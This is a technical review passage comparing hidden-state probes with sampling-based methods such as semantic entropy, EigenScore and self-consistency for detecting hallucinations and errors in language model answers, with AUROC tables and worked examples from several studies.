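Kossen and colleagues wanted the benefits of semantic entropy without the cost of ten extra answers. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the model's greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, and computed the discrete semantic entropy. They then divided the questions into "high" and "low" at the cut-off γ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible:

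γ* = the γ that minimises Σ_low (SE − mean_low)² + Σ_high (SE − mean_high)²

They trained the probes on these labels, which take many samples to produce but need no answer key.

The team compared these probes with correctness probes trained on the same number of questions. They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini, on four sets of factual questions. They don't state whether the Llama and Mistral checkpoints were base or chat versions, so we can't tell from the results whether tuning matters.

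Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes did about equally well on the dataset they were trained on. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe to 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe. On other datasets, the semantic entropy probe led by 0.022 to 0.105 in all six combinations of model and answer length, but semantic entropy computed from ten samples beat both kinds of probe.

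### How narrowing affects the probe's labels

A semantic entropy probe learns from samples, so it misses the same errors that sampling misses. Suppose a tuned model answers 1,000 training questions. All ten samples agree on 400 of them, and 150 of those answers are wrong. Of the answers to the other 600 questions, 350 are wrong. Suppose also that the cut-off between low and high entropy is just above zero.

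| Questions | Number | Semantic entropy label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, right | 250 | low | right |
| Unanimous, wrong | 150 | low | wrong |
| Varied, right | 250 | high | right |
| Varied, wrong | 350 | high | wrong |

All 150 self-consistent errors get the same label as the 250 right answers that the model repeats. A probe that predicted these labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the unanimous questions and 0.60 over the whole set. A probe trained on correctness labels has 150 wrong and 250 right examples among the unanimous questions, and it can learn to separate them if their hidden states differ consistently.

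A real semantic entropy probe predicts its labels imperfectly, and this can help it a little. Its output is a probability, which varies even between questions whose sampled answers all agree. If the model would give a different answer once in fifty samples, ten samples will usually miss it, but the hidden state may still resemble those of questions with varied answers. The probe might then rank some unanimous errors correctly, much as token entropy does. This doesn't help with a misconception that the model has learned firmly, because the training labels for such questions are all "low".

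The cut-off also moves with the data. In the example, suppose that 300 of the varied questions had nine matching answers and one that differed (an entropy of 0.33), and the other 300 had an entropy of 1.5. The rule would then put the cut-off between those two groups, where the total squared error is 19, compared with 205 for a cut-off just above zero, and would label 700 questions "low". In a base checkpoint like Liu's, where most questions are close to the maximum entropy, "low" might only mean that a few of the ten answers matched. Semantic entropy probes trained before and after tuning therefore learn different distinctions, so a change in their AUROC is hard to interpret.

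### Invented details in long answers

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for invented names, dates and citations. They tested five tuned models, concentrating on the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Claude Sonnet 4 used web search to label each detail as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84 per cent. When the team planted 904 errors in reworded Wikipedia text, Claude caught 81 per cent and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unaltered details.

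The linear probe is a logistic regression on a layer near the end of the model. It scores every token, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small added weight matrices in the earlier layers, so it changes the model as well as reading it. The training data totaled about 25,000 answers from all five models.

The team applied semantic entropy to long answers by cutting the text just before each detail and sampling ten continuations. GPT-4.1 grouped the continuations that entailed each other. The table gives AUROCs. Token entropy is the highest value within the detail instead of the average.

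| Test set | Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| | 70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| | 70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| | 70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
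| MATH | 8B | 0.852 | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| | 70B | 0.793 | 0.689 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe scored 0.13 to 0.27 higher than semantic entropy on long answers. On short answers, its lead depended on the model. With the 8B model, token entropy beat the probe on TriviaQA, and semantic entropy slightly beat it on MATH.

The gap between probes and sampling on long answers is poor evidence about the effect of unanimous samples, because sampling can also fail there when correct samples disagree. A sentence that breaks off after "She was born in" can continue with a year or a town, and both may be true. Ten continuations can therefore differ in meaning without any of them being wrong, which raises semantic entropy and makes a correct detail look suspect.

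### An estimate for unanimous trivia questions

The TriviaQA results can tell us more because of how Obeso and colleagues chose the questions. They generated five answers to each question and kept it only if all five were right or all five were wrong. Five right answers to a trivia question nearly always mean the same thing, so semantic entropy should be zero for most of the questions that the model got right. The wrong answers to a question may still differ from one another, so the filter doesn't guarantee agreement.

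Suppose it was zero for all of them, and let s be the share of wrong answers that were unanimous too. A unanimous wrong answer then ties with every right answer, and a varied one ranks as more suspect than all of them, so semantic entropy has

AUROC = (1 − s) × 1 + s × ½ = 1 − s/2

The 70B model's score of 0.810 implies that about 38 per cent of its wrong answers were unanimous, compared with about 18 per cent for the 8B model, which scored 0.910. The higher share in the larger model fits Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up more of the errors in larger models.

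The same reasoning gives a lower limit for the probe. In the worst case, the linear probe ranks every varied wrong answer perfectly and makes all its mistakes on the unanimous ones. If q is its AUROC on unanimous questions, then for the 70B model

0.948 = 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × q

and q is 0.86. For the 8B model the limit is only 0.54, which is barely better than guessing.

These limits assume that all samples agree when the model answers correctly. But GPT-4.1 may have counted some paraphrases as different answers, and ten fresh samples may have included a wrong one. If a fifth of the correctly answered questions had some entropy, and questions with varied wrong answers ranked above them 80 per cent of the time, the limit for the 70B model would fall to about 0.76. That would still be a strong result for a large tuned model, although it doesn't show what the probe was detecting.

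### Answers supplied by a benchmark

The widest gap between the two methods comes from Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. The study used 4-bit instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 400 items from each of four datasets. It compared linear probes with self-consistency (agreement between five samples, in exact wording or in embeddings) and with INSIDE, a method that measures how much the hidden states of ten samples differ. The INSIDE score, called the EigenScore, is

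EigenScore = log det(XXᵀ/D + αI)

Each row of X is the last hidden state of one sample, minus the average over the samples. D is the number of entries in that vector, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small constant, here 0.001. If the ten texts are identical, X is zero and the score is 10 · log 0.001, or −69, whether the answer is right or wrong. Samples that share a meaning but differ in wording can still get different scores.

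The table shows the range of AUROCs over the three models.

| Dataset | Linear probe | INSIDE | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.478–0.541 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions with a text supplied) | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.465–0.522 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.425–0.502 |
| Synthetic statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.500–0.502 |

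The sampling scores are near 0.5 because of the test design. The benchmark, not the models, supplied one right and one wrong answer to each prompt. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the supplied answer, while the sampling methods used only the prompt and so could not distinguish the two answers. Any score that depends only on the prompt has an AUROC of 0.5 in such a test, even if it perfectly measures how often the model's own answers would be right.

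Aiersilan recognises this and attributes the low scores to the protocol. The study also shows no sign that the samples had become too alike. Exact-match self-consistency stayed near 0.5 partly because the sampled texts rarely matched word for word.

Some of the probe scores are doubtful too:

- **Repeated items.** The generator for the synthetic set has 78 facts and makes one true and one false item from each. That gives 156 items, but the study reports 400. Unless the generator also varied the wording, many items must be repeats, and a random split would put copies in both the training and the test data.
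- **Choice of layer.** The reported AUROC is the best over about 30 layers on the held-out test items, which favours the probe slightly.
- **Surface differences.** On HaluEval, a simple measure of how widely the model's first block spreads its attention reached 0.87 to 0.94. Attention tends to spread more over longer texts, so right and wrong answers may differ in length, and the study has no control for this.

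An advantage of pairing each question with both a right and a wrong answer is that a probe can't separate the answers by recognising hard questions or unfamiliar topics. The TruthfulQA scores must depend on differences between the answers themselves, in either truth or style. But judging a supplied answer is a different task from detecting the model's own repeated errors.

### Training on labelled answers

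Part of a correctness probe's lead over semantic entropy could come from training on labelled answers, and any other method trained on the same answers might do equally well.

Labels can't improve the AUROC of semantic entropy used alone, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and rescaling a single score to fit the labels doesn't change that order. A fair comparison for the probe is a classifier trained on the same labelled questions without access to hidden states. It could combine semantic entropy, token entropy, the probability and length of the answer, and the text of the question and answer. All of these except semantic entropy still vary across questions whose sampled answers all agree. In the study of company accounts, Wang trained a classifier on output scores, and the probe clearly outperformed it on at least one common type of error.

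Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination, which gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples of this task improved the results only marginally, so labels alone were evidently not enough to close the gap with probes. However, these figures are for whole sentences and aren't directly comparable with those for single details.

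The same study suggests that the probes depend little on the internal state of the model that wrote the answer. LoRA probes on one model detected invented details in another model's answers nearly as well as in their own model's, with scores usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. A probe trained with labels on a second model is therefore another strong alternative, like Tan and colleagues' verifiers.

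In one programming study, most of the large gap between probes and sampling is not due to labels. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two tuned models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs per problem and then answer yes or no on whether each program was correct. They used the probability of "Yes" as a confidence score, which requires neither labelled answers nor comparison between samples. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether at least half of a model's programs for a problem pass the tests. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks.

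| Model and benchmark | EigenScore | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.504 | 0.877 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.660 | 0.698 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.518 | 0.678 | 0.712 |

For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the probe beat the EigenScore by 0.40, but confidence, which needs no training, beat the EigenScore by 0.37. The EigenScore is a weak detector there, perhaps because two programs can do the same job with very different code. We can infer little from this comparison about semantic entropy on short factual answers, where samples with the same meaning are easier to group.

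### Difficulty, topic and length

A probe can also score well by recognising the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Kossen and colleagues, for example, found that their probes on Llama-2-7B predicted semantic entropy very well on biomedical questions, even from early layers. They traced this to the dataset's many yes-no questions, which leave little room for disagreement, so the probe only had to recognise the form of the question. Yes-no questions also produce unanimous errors easily. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of answering "yes" each time, ten sampled answers will all be "yes" 35 per cent of the time, whether or not "yes" is right.

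Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, measured how much of a probe's score comes from the length of the prompt. The tuned model Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 40 per cent of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks at the first attempt. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for the number of tokens in the prompt. Both figures are averages over 50 random splits, and Di Cicco chose the probe's layer using only the training part of each split.

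Di Cicco then removed the effect of prompt length from each of the hidden states' 2,560 entries by fitting a straight line against length on the training tasks and subtracting its prediction. A probe on what remained still scored 0.842. The subtraction removes only straight-line effects, but more flexible models of prompt length did no better than the simple one, so length probably explains only a small part of the score.

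Difficulty could explain much more. The tasks come in three tiers (easy, medium and hard), and Di Cicco doesn't report how well the tier alone predicts success. Suppose the tiers were equally common and the model solved 80, 35 and 5 per cent of them. The overall rate would be 40 per cent, as in the experiment, and the tier alone would predict success with an AUROC of 0.85. In this hypothetical case, a probe could come close to the reported score by recognising only difficulty. The study also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, so a probe could score higher by recognising tasks that need long programs.

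Campos and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing programs written for the same problem, so that probes couldn't use the problem's difficulty to tell them apart. They trained probes on hidden states from three positions.

| Hidden state from | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
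| End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| The later verdict | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, including the code raised the overall AUROC by only 0.004, so the probe was mostly detecting problems that the model fails. For gpt-oss, including the code raised it by 0.144, and the probe could also distinguish correct from incorrect programs for the same problem. How much difficulty matters evidently depends on the model, and it can't be determined from a single AUROC over all programs.

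A probe's poor ranking of answers to the same question matters much less on unanimous questions, where the model always gives the same answer and there is no other to compare it with. Identifying the kind of question the model gets wrong is then a legitimate way to detect the error. In Wang's study, too, the probe had most of its advantage on unanimous questions before the model began to answer.

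Hard questions tend to produce varied answers, so testing only on questions where all the sampled answers agree removes many of the hard ones. A probe that mainly detects difficulty may then do much worse than its score on the whole set suggests. If the probe only recognises topics or text length, a classifier trained on the text could detect errors just as well without access to the model's activations. Researchers could check this by training a text classifier on the same labels and comparing it with the probe on the same unanimous questions.

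### New data

Trained detectors can also lose their lead when the questions change. Campos and colleagues trained probes on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested them on programs in another. No problem appeared in both the training and test data. The probes predicted either whether the program was correct or whether the model's own verdict on it was correct. Each cell gives the AUROC in the training language, then in a new one.

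| Prediction | Qwen3-Coder, probe | Qwen3-Coder, confidence | gpt-oss, probe | gpt-oss, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program correct? | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.859 → 0.693 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Is the verdict correct? | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.542 → 0.536 |

When predicting whether a program was correct, the probe lost most of its lead over confidence for Qwen3-Coder and all of it for gpt-oss. When predicting whether the verdict was correct, it kept a lead on average in both models, though a small one for Qwen3-Coder.

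Changing the benchmark hurt predictions of verdicts more than predictions of program correctness. A verdict probe for gpt-oss trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.829 there but 0.478 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. The Qwen3-Coder correctness probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained on BigCodeBench. Campos and colleagues attribute this better transfer mainly to the probe recognising difficult problems. In this case, that shortcut made the probe more reliable on new data.

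The researchers also tried to make the probes more robust by restricting them to six directions in the hidden state that control the model's verdict. They found these directions by copying parts of the hidden state from one run into another and searching for the parts that transferred the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, a probe limited to these directions scored 0.728 in a new language, against 0.668 for the ordinary probe. For gpt-oss it scored 0.646, slightly below the ordinary probe's 0.668, so the restriction doesn't help with every model.

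Probes can transfer better on factual questions. Obeso and colleagues found that linear probes trained only on long answers from the 8B model scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA when both were tested on TriviaQA. Probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

A probe's failure on new data matters at least as much on questions where all samples agree as it does elsewhere, because disagreement between samples can't serve as a fallback there. The remaining option that needs no labels is a score based on the model's own probabilities, such as confidence or token entropy. In the programming tests, confidence detected errors about equally well when the language changed, but it was sometimes close to guessing even before the change. Semantic entropy probes did better than correctness probes on new datasets in 2024, but they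 are trained on labels that put self-consistent errors in the same class as firmly known facts, so their better transfer is unlikely to help with the errors that sampling misses.
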